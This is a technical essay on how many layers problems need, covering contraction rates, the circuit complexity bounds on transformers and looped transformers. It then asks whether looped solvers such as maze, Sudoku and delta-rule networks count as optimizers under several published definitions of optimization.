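A neural ODE adds layers between the existing ones instead of after them. For example, three halving layers are Euler steps of length 1/3 for the equation dx/ds = 1.5(1 − x), with s running from 0 to 1. They take 9 to 2, while six steps of half the length take it to 2.42. As we add more layers, the output converges to the exact solution at s = 1, which is about 2.79, rather than to the fixed point at 1. To get closer to the fixed point, we would have to run the equation past s = 1, but a network with different weights at every depth has no weights for that range.

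Researchers can also study a family of networks of increasing depth. If they train each network separately, any limit of the outputs describes what training produces at large depth, and no single forward pass approaches it. Complexity theorists instead construct the whole family by a rule, with depth growing with input length.

### How many steps a contraction needs

In a model without any extension, if every layer applies the same contraction with factor L, the distance to the target after T steps is at most L^T times the starting distance. Guaranteeing a reduction to 1% of the starting distance takes 7 steps at L = 0.5, 44 at L = 0.9 and 459 at L = 0.99. With one step per layer, 32 layers are enough to guarantee this reduction only if L is at most about 0.87, and 80 layers only if L is at most about 0.94.

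Factors close to 1 are typical of ill-conditioned problems, where the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. For the loss ½(u² + 19v²), a gradient step of size η multiplies u by 1 − η and v by 1 − 19η. Steps larger than 2/19 make v grow, while small steps hardly change u. The best compromise is η = 0.1, which multiplies u by 0.9 and v by −0.9. If the steepest direction has κ times the curvature of the shallowest, the best fixed step size gives L = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to κ.

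Layers with different weights don't have to compromise. A step of size 1/19 sets v to exactly zero, and a step of size 1 then does the same for u. Two different layers therefore solve a problem on which one repeated layer needs 44 steps to get within 1%. This requires knowing both curvatures in advance. If we know only that they lie somewhere between 1 and κ, the best schedule of step sizes comes from Chebyshev polynomials, and its length grows with the square root of κ:

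| Curvature ratio κ | Best L with one step size | Steps to reach 1% | Steps with the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 19 | 0.9 | 44 | 12 |
| 199 | 0.99 | 459 | 38 |

The five-layer regression transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained seem to use different step sizes at different layers, since matching them required tuning a separate step size for every layer.

Accelerated methods use information from earlier states. Attractor Models use one such method, Anderson acceleration, as their solver, but Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that it improved quality only marginally, perhaps because the backbone's proposal is already near the fixed point. Starting closer to the fixed point can replace many steps. If each step multiplies the error by L = 0.9, starting with a tenth of the error saves 22 steps.

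Newton's method for finding a root of a function also uses the function's slope, and near the solution it roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, three steps give 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, the last of which is off by about 0.000002. A slow rate is thus a property of the method, and another method may solve the same problem in a few layers.

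### Transformers as shallow circuits

Complexity theorists use Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that output 0 or 1, to study what no method could do in a few layers. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that must be done in sequence. Each circuit accepts inputs of one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

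TC0 is the class of problems that a family of circuits, one for each input length n, can solve with constant depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that these circuits are a natural comparison because a transformer also processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is.

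A constant-depth circuit with MAJORITY gates can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. With some constant inputs added, a MAJORITY gate can test whether at least k of the bits are 1. One layer of these gates, one for each k, determines the exact count, and a few more layers determine whether the count is odd. Parity is therefore in TC0 and doesn't require a long sequence of steps, even though looped networks solved it gradually from left to right.

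Merrill and Sabharwal proved the main theorem about transformers in 2023, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates it. If the number of layers is constant and every number has on the order of log n bits, a circuit family in TC0 can compute one forward pass. That precision is enough to store a position in the text or count its tokens. According to *LED* (2026), if the number of bits is also constant, one pass falls within AC0, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates. Some limit on precision is necessary, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode the whole text.

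Real models use fixed number formats, often with 16 bits. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) points out that log n is only 16 to 20 at context lengths of 64,000 to a million tokens, so either assumption plausibly describes these models.

### Which limits are proved

The theorem gives an upper bound on what one pass can compute. Showing that a transformer cannot solve some problem also requires a proof that the problem lies outside the class.

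Some limits on constant-depth transformers are proven without relying on a conjecture. Parity lies outside AC0, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes, so no transformer with constant depth and constant precision can compute parity at every length. At logarithmic precision, simulating a forward pass takes only a logarithmic amount of memory, and the space hierarchy theorem proves that some problems need more. One of them is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size.

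A standard example of the limits researchers cite most often is the problem of finding the combined effect of a list of n permutations from A5, a set of 60 ways to rearrange five objects. Counting how often each permutation appears is not enough, because their order matters. One can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one permutation remains, in a number of rounds proportional to log n. This places the problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth whose gates take at most two inputs.

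NC1 contains TC0, and most researchers believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* states that one pass can do no better than guess on long A5 problems. At logarithmic precision, this claim has to depend on the conjecture that NC1 is larger, because an unconditional proof that the A5 problem lies outside TC0 would prove that the two classes differ.

Such a proof seems distant. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved the known limits on circuits with only two layers of threshold gates, which generalize MAJORITY gates. In a talk in April 2026, Chen and colleagues said that whether TC0 contains all of NEXP, a very large class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time even to check, is a big open problem. This doesn't conflict with the result about Hex, because the open problem allows an unrelated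 circuit for every input length, whereas a transformer uses the same weights for every length.

The AI-generated proofs of late 2026 have not settled the matter either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers the October release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and no heading mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

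Widely used conjectures can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which many hardness results depended, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The limits on transformers don't use that hypothesis, but its failure is a reason to distinguish tasks that are proven impossible from tasks that are impossible if TC0 and NC1 differ.

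### Following pointers by doubling

Problems that seem to require many sequential steps can sometimes be solved in far fewer. Suppose eight items form the chain 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6, where each item points to the next and item 6 points to itself. Following one link at a time from item 1, we need seven lookups to reach the end.

Repeated doubling is faster. In every round, each item replaces its pointer with the pointer of the item it currently points to, so all pointers reach twice as far as before:

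| Reach of pointers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 links | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 links | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 links | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Three rounds are enough here, and 20 for a million items. In a transformer, attention can carry out a round by having each token look up the token it points to and copy that token's pointer.

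Every round applies the same update, and the last row is a fixed point. However, the process doesn't recover from disturbances, because each round overwrites the original links. If we change the pointer of item 7 from 8 to 7 after the first round, item 1 ends up pointing to 7 and stays there. A slower update keeps the original links and uses them at every step. Each item copies the current answer of the item it originally pointed to, and item 6 always resets its own answer to 6. This reaches the right answers from any starting state, but it can take as many steps as there are items. For this problem, only the slower update qualifies as an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but a fixed number of layers is less able to finish it than the faster update.

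### What logarithmic depth adds

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that looped transformers can use doubling to solve two general problems if the number of loops grows with log n. One is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. For every pair of points, the transformer stores whether a path of at most 1 link connects them, then at most 2, 4 and so on. At each doubling, it checks whether some midpoint is within the current length of both points. The construction has 17 initial layers, two layers that repeat once per doubling, and one final layer.

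The other problem is recognizing regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one left-to-right pass. Parity and the A5 problem are both examples. Under standard conjectures, no constant-depth transformer can solve connectivity or recognize all regular languages at every input length.

The proofs assume an idealized form of attention and a modified normalization. Because the same layers run in every loop, they also have to erase each temporary value they no longer need, which they do by adding its negative. Cancellation between layers in these networks therefore removes temporary storage, which is one of the two explanations for the cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues found in trained models.

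By the same results, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize a regular language on inputs of length n if the layers may have different weights. The brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which are the values without the rounding. For connectivity, 32 layers can handle 128 points, but the construction also needs n³ blank padding tokens, which is more than two million for 128 points.

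Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, because one pass stays within TC0 even if the width or the number of padding tokens grows polynomially with the input length. Generating text step by step can exceed the limit of one pass, because each new token becomes input to another pass and so adds to the number of layers that run in sequence. But the text has to be long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model stays within TC0 if the number of tokens it generates is proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

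More loops make transformers more powerful. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), padded transformers that loop on the order of (log n)ᵈ times can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ if precision grows with the input, and exactly those in ACᵈ if precision is constant. These classes are defined like TC0 and AC0, but with depth on the order of (log n)ᵈ. Merrill and Sabharwal add that, if another widely held conjecture is true, looping (log n)ᵈ times is not enough, for any fixed d, to solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit.

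### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on the A5 problem by training ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences. For each network size, they recorded the longest input on which the best of several training runs was at least 95% accurate.

For trained networks of 6 to 24 layers with a width of 512, the input length they could handle grew almost exponentially with depth. It doubled with every 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 that the theoretical construction needs. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, doubling the width added only about 7 symbols, which agrees with the theory, though the comparison covered just four widths. In *Ceiling of a Task*, small transformers that answered in one pass also failed beyond a certain input length, which increased with the number of layers.

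Both experiments used networks trained specifically for the task. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that large language models use more layers on harder problems, so these models may leave much of their depth unused.

The circuit limits also can't explain why feedforward networks did so badly on Sudoku, because those limits concern inputs of growing length and every puzzle in the benchmark has 81 cells. For a fixed size, some shallow circuit always exists, even if it is an impossibly large table of all the answers. The immediate problem was generalization, not a shortage of layers. EqR's use of tens of thousands of layer applications also doesn't prove that Sudoku requires that many consecutive steps, because a different update might need far fewer.

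## Are these systems optimizing or only computing a function?

The number of layers a problem needs doesn't determine whether those layers optimize anything. The table scores nine lines of evidence against the four questions from the first section. Three rows cover ordinary transformers, which researchers have studied by decoding their states, removing or comparing layers, and damaging single components.

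| Case | Steps improve the estimate | Repetition has a limit | State returns after a disturbance | Updates depend on an objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual image classifiers | On average | No single update | Untested | No | The blocks tend to lower the loss, but the loss depends on a label the network never receives. |
| Transformers read through a lens | On average | No single update | Partly, after early changes | Not shown | Predictions improve with depth, but a late overwrite changes the kind of answer. |
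| Transformers with layers skipped or compared | Partly | No single update | Partly | Not shown | Neighbouring early layers partly offset each other, but late layers respond little to a missing one. |
| Self-repair in transformers | Not always | No single update | Partly | Not shown | Later components reduce some damage, but many oppose the same signal when nothing is damaged. |
| Maze and parity networks | Usually | Yes, a point or a cycle | Yes, in the best networks | Not shown | They recover from a replaced state, but one of them seems to follow a local rule. |
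| Deep equilibrium models | Not required | Under extra conditions | Under extra conditions | In some designs | A contraction has one attracting fixed point, which need not minimize a meaningful energy. |
| Sudoku solvers | Not steadily | Usually | Within a basin | Not shown | Runs change right entries as well as wrong ones, and some settle on a wrong answer. |
| Looped language models | Up to about the trained number of loops | In some models | Mainly with input injection | Not shown | Many states settle, but nobody has identified a loss that the loop descends. |
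| Layers that run an optimizer | On the inner loss | For some update rules | Partly | Yes, by design | The update follows from a written loss, though one design works as well when retrained to climb it. |

"Not shown" means that no experiment changed a candidate objective inside the trained network, left everything else alone, and found that the network's result changed to match. Flint's definition mainly concerns whether a system recovers after a disturbance. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues requires both an objective and a search. Only systems whose designers built in an objective come close to satisfying both definitions.

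A system can optimize and compute a function at the same time. Flint's square-root program computes a function, and so does every looped solver with a fixed starting point and a fixed number of steps. Without noise, 16 iterations of EqR, Huang and colleagues' Sudoku solver, give the same result as a 672-layer feedforward stack made of copies of the same two layers. Calling such a system an optimizer adds to this description only if it helps predict what happens when someone intervenes on the system.

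### Why a looped solver fits Flint's definition

We can apply Flint's definition to a looped solver by treating its latent state, the list of numbers that the loop updates, as the configuration and holding the weights and the puzzle fixed. The basin of attraction is the set of states from which the loop reaches its answer, and the target set contains the states where it ends up. The best maze networks return to the right answer after researchers replace the whole state with one from another maze. Flint's square-root program qualifies as optimizing because it recovers when someone overwrites its guess, so the maze networks seem to qualify too. The definition does not depend on whether a programmer wrote the system or training produced it.

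The definition also requires the tendency to persist despite disturbances. One reader of Flint's essay pointed out that this clause is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will still reach the target. If a network applies the same update at every step, overwriting its state with random numbers mid-run is the same as starting from a new random state with fewer steps left, so EqR's random starts already test this kind of disturbance. Swapping in the final state from another maze is a different test, because random sampling would almost never produce a state that encodes another maze's answer.

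How reliably a solver recovers also depends on how long it can run. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) varied the starting states of looped solvers across two-dimensional slices of the latent space and recorded how long each run took to settle. On hard puzzles the settling times formed a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale, and a tiny change in the starting state could lengthen a run by orders of magnitude. They found this with EqR on Sudoku, FPRM on mazes, Parcae on number puzzles and TRM on visual puzzles.

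All of these starts may still lead to the same answer, which would satisfy Flint's definition. But real runs have a step limit, and Flint also considers a version that applies only up to a time T. If one start takes 20 steps and a nearby one takes 2,000, a solver that stops after 100 steps recovers only from the first.

### How small the target is

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes Flint's terms more precise for a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A pattern of cells is robust for a target if it reaches the target in every context from a given set. A stricter version also requires it to stay there. HRM meets only the weaker condition on some nearly complete Sudoku puzzles, where it finds the right answer and then loses it. A maze network that alternates between two states can still stay within the set of states that decode to the right path, so its target should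 be that set rather than a single state.

The definition also requires the target to be small compared with the basin, but it is unclear how to measure their sizes. A latent space is continuous, so a single fixed point has zero volume. If size means volume, every contraction meets this requirement, even one that only resets its state to zero. One can also enlarge the basin by adding unused variables that the update always resets. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers counting the configurations in the target or measuring how complex it is to describe, but does not choose between them.

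Counting decoded answers avoids these problems. Lai and colleagues trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, where each unknown is 0, 1 or 2. This gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers, so if only one is correct, the target is one in 6,561. For a classifier with ten classes, the target is one in ten, however many numbers the state contains.

Under Flint's definition, the target must be small but need not be correct, so a solver that returns to the same wrong grid from every start also satisfies it. In Lai and colleagues' small model, training made the target both smaller and more accurate. Early in training, the model's runs ended at many different answers, most of them wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became unstable and runs began to converge to the correct one.

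### Which disturbances count

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* distinguishes disturbances that arise within a system from those imposed from outside. Its main example is an "eater", a pattern that absorbs certain moving patterns and returns to its original form. The moving pattern can be on the grid from the beginning, so the collision needs no outside intervention. Similarly, the noise EqR adds at every step is part of its normal run, whereas swapping its maze state is an outside intervention.

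Flint's definition allows disturbances that the system would not normally meet. One can also redraw the system's boundary to include the researcher. But training with noise directly rewards recovery from noise, so recovery from a state unlike any in training is stronger evidence of a general tendency.

Some disturbances are so easy to withstand that they can't show whether a system is optimizing. The Game of Life post first classed the empty grid as an optimizing system because stray cells placed on it die out, but later withdrew the example because stray cells also die out in the empty areas of any finite pattern. The equivalent mistake with a network would be to change values that no later layer uses and count the unchanged answer as a recovery.

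Robustness can also conflict with retargetability. The post gives the example of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that is easy to retarget by changing its input and is therefore not robust to disturbances that reach the input. Looped solvers recover from changes to the latent state, but changing a clue in the puzzle can lead them to a different answer.

### Why settling may not be search

On the internal-search view, a looped solver may be no more of an optimizer than a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Hubinger and colleagues want to know whether a system has a coherent objective of its own, which could differ from the one it was trained on. They assume that search is a reason to expect such an objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Daniel Filan, whose *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* popularized the bottle-cap example, likewise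 regards agency as a fact about how a system works mechanically. On this view, recovering from disturbances is not enough to make a system an optimizer, so researchers have to examine the mechanism behind the recovery.

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process generates options, gets feedback on each and returns one of them. A control process follows a single path and corrects its course, as a heat-seeking missile does. The missile's target is small only compared with the other places it could have reached.

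A single run of a looped solver looks more like control than selection, because it has one state at a time and no evident list of options or scores. It still resembles selection in that only the final answer matters, and researchers can run the solver from other starting points to see where it would have ended.

Lai and colleagues' results make the comparison with control less clear. They decoded slow runs and found that the state lingered near answers that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with repeated digits or maze routes into dead ends. These states are saddle points, which attract nearby states along some directions and repel them along others. A run can therefore approach a wrong answer, stay near it for a while and then leave.

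In runs that switched between answers more often, small differences between states also tended to grow more. Harder puzzles could cause both effects, so the correlation doesn't show that switching helps find the solution. In the small equation solver, however, only the unknowns that required several steps of elimination produced this growth, which links it to the difficult part of the problem.

A system can pass through several answers without comparing them. Its state can leave a saddle point because small deviations grow there, even if no component computes a score. The results suggest a form of trial and error but do not show what objective, if any, the system optimizes.

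Following a single path does not by itself rule out search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating several candidates before returning the best one, with gradient descent as a central example and a thermostat as a counterexample. Gradient descent also follows one path, but it uses the slope to evaluate an objective at each point. By this standard, a looped solver could count as searching if researchers found a similar evaluation inside it.

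### Halting scores, restarts and inner loops

EqR does contain one kind of evaluation. Alongside each answer, an output layer produces a score trained to predict whether that answer is correct. With the learned stopping rule, the program keeps updating its answer until the score is high enough, which amounts to a simple search. But the score only determines when to stop and does not guide the updates. Replacing it could therefore change which of the successive answers the program returns, but not the answers themselves.

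Restarting EqR and keeping the run with the lowest fixed-point error fits the definition of search better. If someone changed the selection rule to pick the run with the largest digit in the top left corner, the program would return a different answer whenever another run had a larger digit there than the lowest-error run. The complete program therefore searches for an answer that scores well on an explicit objective.

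However, the researchers wrote this selection step themselves, so it does not show that the trained network performs a search.

The case for calling a layer an optimizer is stronger when it has an explicit inner loop. If gradient descent is a form of search, a layer that takes gradient steps on its fast weights is searching too. But it may not meet the requirement that an optimizer explicitly represent its objective. The delta rule updates the layer's memory by η(v − Wk)kᵀ, a formula derived from a squared error that the layer need not compute.

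The same problem arises with an ordinary numerical method. Repeating

y ← y(1.5 − xy²/2)

from a suitable start makes y approach 1/√x. For x = 4, the value goes from 0.6 to 0.468, 0.497 and 0.49997, close to the correct answer of 0.5. This is Newton's method for making 1/y² equal to x, but the program never calculates the difference between the two.

In an online discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, one participant suggested a looser criterion, that a person should be able to work out the objective fairly directly from the update rule, without simulating the whole process. The delta rule and MesaNet meet this criterion. They optimize how well a small memory fits the text so far, which is only one part of predicting the next token. The network around the memory can also adapt to an unexpected objective. LaCT, for example, performed about as well when retrained with gradient ascent.

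### Why a falling quantity proves little

A sceptic could say that all these systems simply compute functions, and that calling them optimizers adds nothing. For any output, one can define an objective that equals 1 if the system produces that output and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to show how trivial a behavioral objective can be. Similarly, the number of layers left to run in an ordinary transformer falls at every step, but nobody would call minimizing that number the network's objective.

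A quantity that depends on the state is not much harder to find. Suppose repeated updates take z₀ to z₁, z₂ and so on, and approach a fixed point z* quickly enough for the following sum to be finite:

V(z₀) = ‖z₀ − z*‖² + ‖z₁ − z*‖² + ‖z₂ − z*‖² + …

After one update, the first term disappears and the rest stay the same. V therefore falls at every step until the state reaches z*, whatever the update was designed to do.

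This works even if the distance to the fixed point sometimes increases. For example, the update that takes (u, v) to (0.5u, 0.5v + u) moves the state from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.25, 1) and (0.125, 0.75), and the state eventually approaches (0, 0). Its distance from (0, 0) rises from 1 to 1.12 before falling to 1.03 and 0.76, while V falls at every step, from 4.30 to 3.30, 2.05 and 0.98. A stable equilibrium usually has a quantity that decreases like this, so finding such a quantity is weak evidence of optimization.

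V also fails the looser test for an objective. A useful objective explains the updates without requiring knowledge of their result, but calculating V from its definition requires knowing where the run ends and adding up all the distances along the way. With the delta rule, a person can identify the squared error from the formula before running anything.

*Defining optimization* notes that there is no accepted formal definition of the term. It accepts that systems with attractors, even very simple ones, count as optimizers, and suggests that agents are the more interesting cases. This avoids an arbitrary boundary, but it also means showing that a looped network has an attractor establishes relatively little.

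One could instead define optimization by its effects, so that a component optimizes for a goal if removing or scrambling the component would lead to a worse result for that goal. In a neural network, this is an ablation test, which every useful layer would pass. Filan rejects such definitions because they include things that are not optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that they also exclude some things that are optimizers. For example, if a second solver takes over whenever the first fails, removing the first may not change the result, even though the first normally solves the problem. Self-repair causes the same problem for ablation experiments.

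### What the label can still predict

A network's input-output function gives the output for each input when the network starts and stops as usual, but it doesn't determine what happens if someone changes the state halfway through or runs the network for longer. Calling the network an optimizer is useful if it leads to correct predictions in these cases.

If a looped network is optimizing, it should recover after its state is replaced, and extra steps should preserve or improve its answer. The best maze networks do recover, but the Ouro models' answers get worse when they run more loops than in training. A looped network can therefore improve its estimate for several steps without having the long-run behaviour expected of an optimizer.

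Changing the objective gives the most specific predictions. For example, if later text pairs a stored key with a new value, we can use the delta rule's squared error to predict the value that the memory will approach and the path it will take.

Such predictions can also show that a proposed objective is wrong. The maze network that left whole loops in its answers is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but someone who assumed it minimized path length would predict its answers wrongly.

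### Optimizers that do not iterate

Some programs find a minimum without gradually improving an estimate. To minimize 2x² − 12x, a program can calculate the derivative, 4x − 12, set it to zero and solve to get x = 3. It makes no initial guess and compares no candidates. Readers of Flint's essay therefore objected that a definition based on a path towards a target would exclude a clear case of optimization.

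One reply is that running the program is itself a path through the possible states of the computer's memory. The output location ends up containing 3 regardless of what it contained before the program writes the answer. But the program is robust only to certain changes made at certain times. Changing the stored 12 to 20 after the program calculates the derivative gives 5 instead of 3, and the program will not repair its answer if someone changes it afterwards.

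This reply also makes the definition too broad. Any program that writes an answer to memory erases whatever was there before, so if overwriting an old output were enough, almost every program would qualify, including the face-identifying network that Flint excludes.

The closed-form program still depends on an objective. Given a different function of the same kind, it finds that function's minimum. It therefore passes the fourth test in the opening section, even though it doesn't improve an estimate or recover from most disturbances. Running it repeatedly would make it a contraction with factor 0, which would correct a changed answer in a single step.

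MesaNet uses an iterative solver, but solving the same equations directly would give almost the same output. A feedforward network could therefore compute the minimum of some objective without gradual refinement. To show that a network computes such a minimum, researchers would have to identify the objective and check that the output changes correctly when they change the objective.

### Internal estimates and the outside world

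A Sudoku solver that passed all these tests would still only be optimizing numbers in its own memory. If someone changed a digit in the printed solution, the solver would not correct it, because no information from the page reaches its latent state. Demski compares this distinction to the difference between a map and its territory. A search can find the best option according to a model of the world, but a controller succeeds only if its actions work in the world itself.

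A chess program searches through possible moves inside the computer, makes one on the board, and searches again after its opponent replies. Each search optimizes an estimate of which move is best, and the sequence of moves steers the game.

A system can also steer something outside itself without any internal refinement. A simple thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. This rule involves no search or repeated estimate, but the room still returns to about 20 degrees after someone briefly opens a window. The correction happens through the room, whose temperature determines what the thermostat does next.

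A feedforward network that steers a car could work the same way. Each forward pass computes one steering command from one camera image, and the next image shows the effect of that command. The car could return to its lane after a gust of wind even if the network never corrected an error in its own hidden state. A test of the network and car together would have to disturb the car's position on the road.
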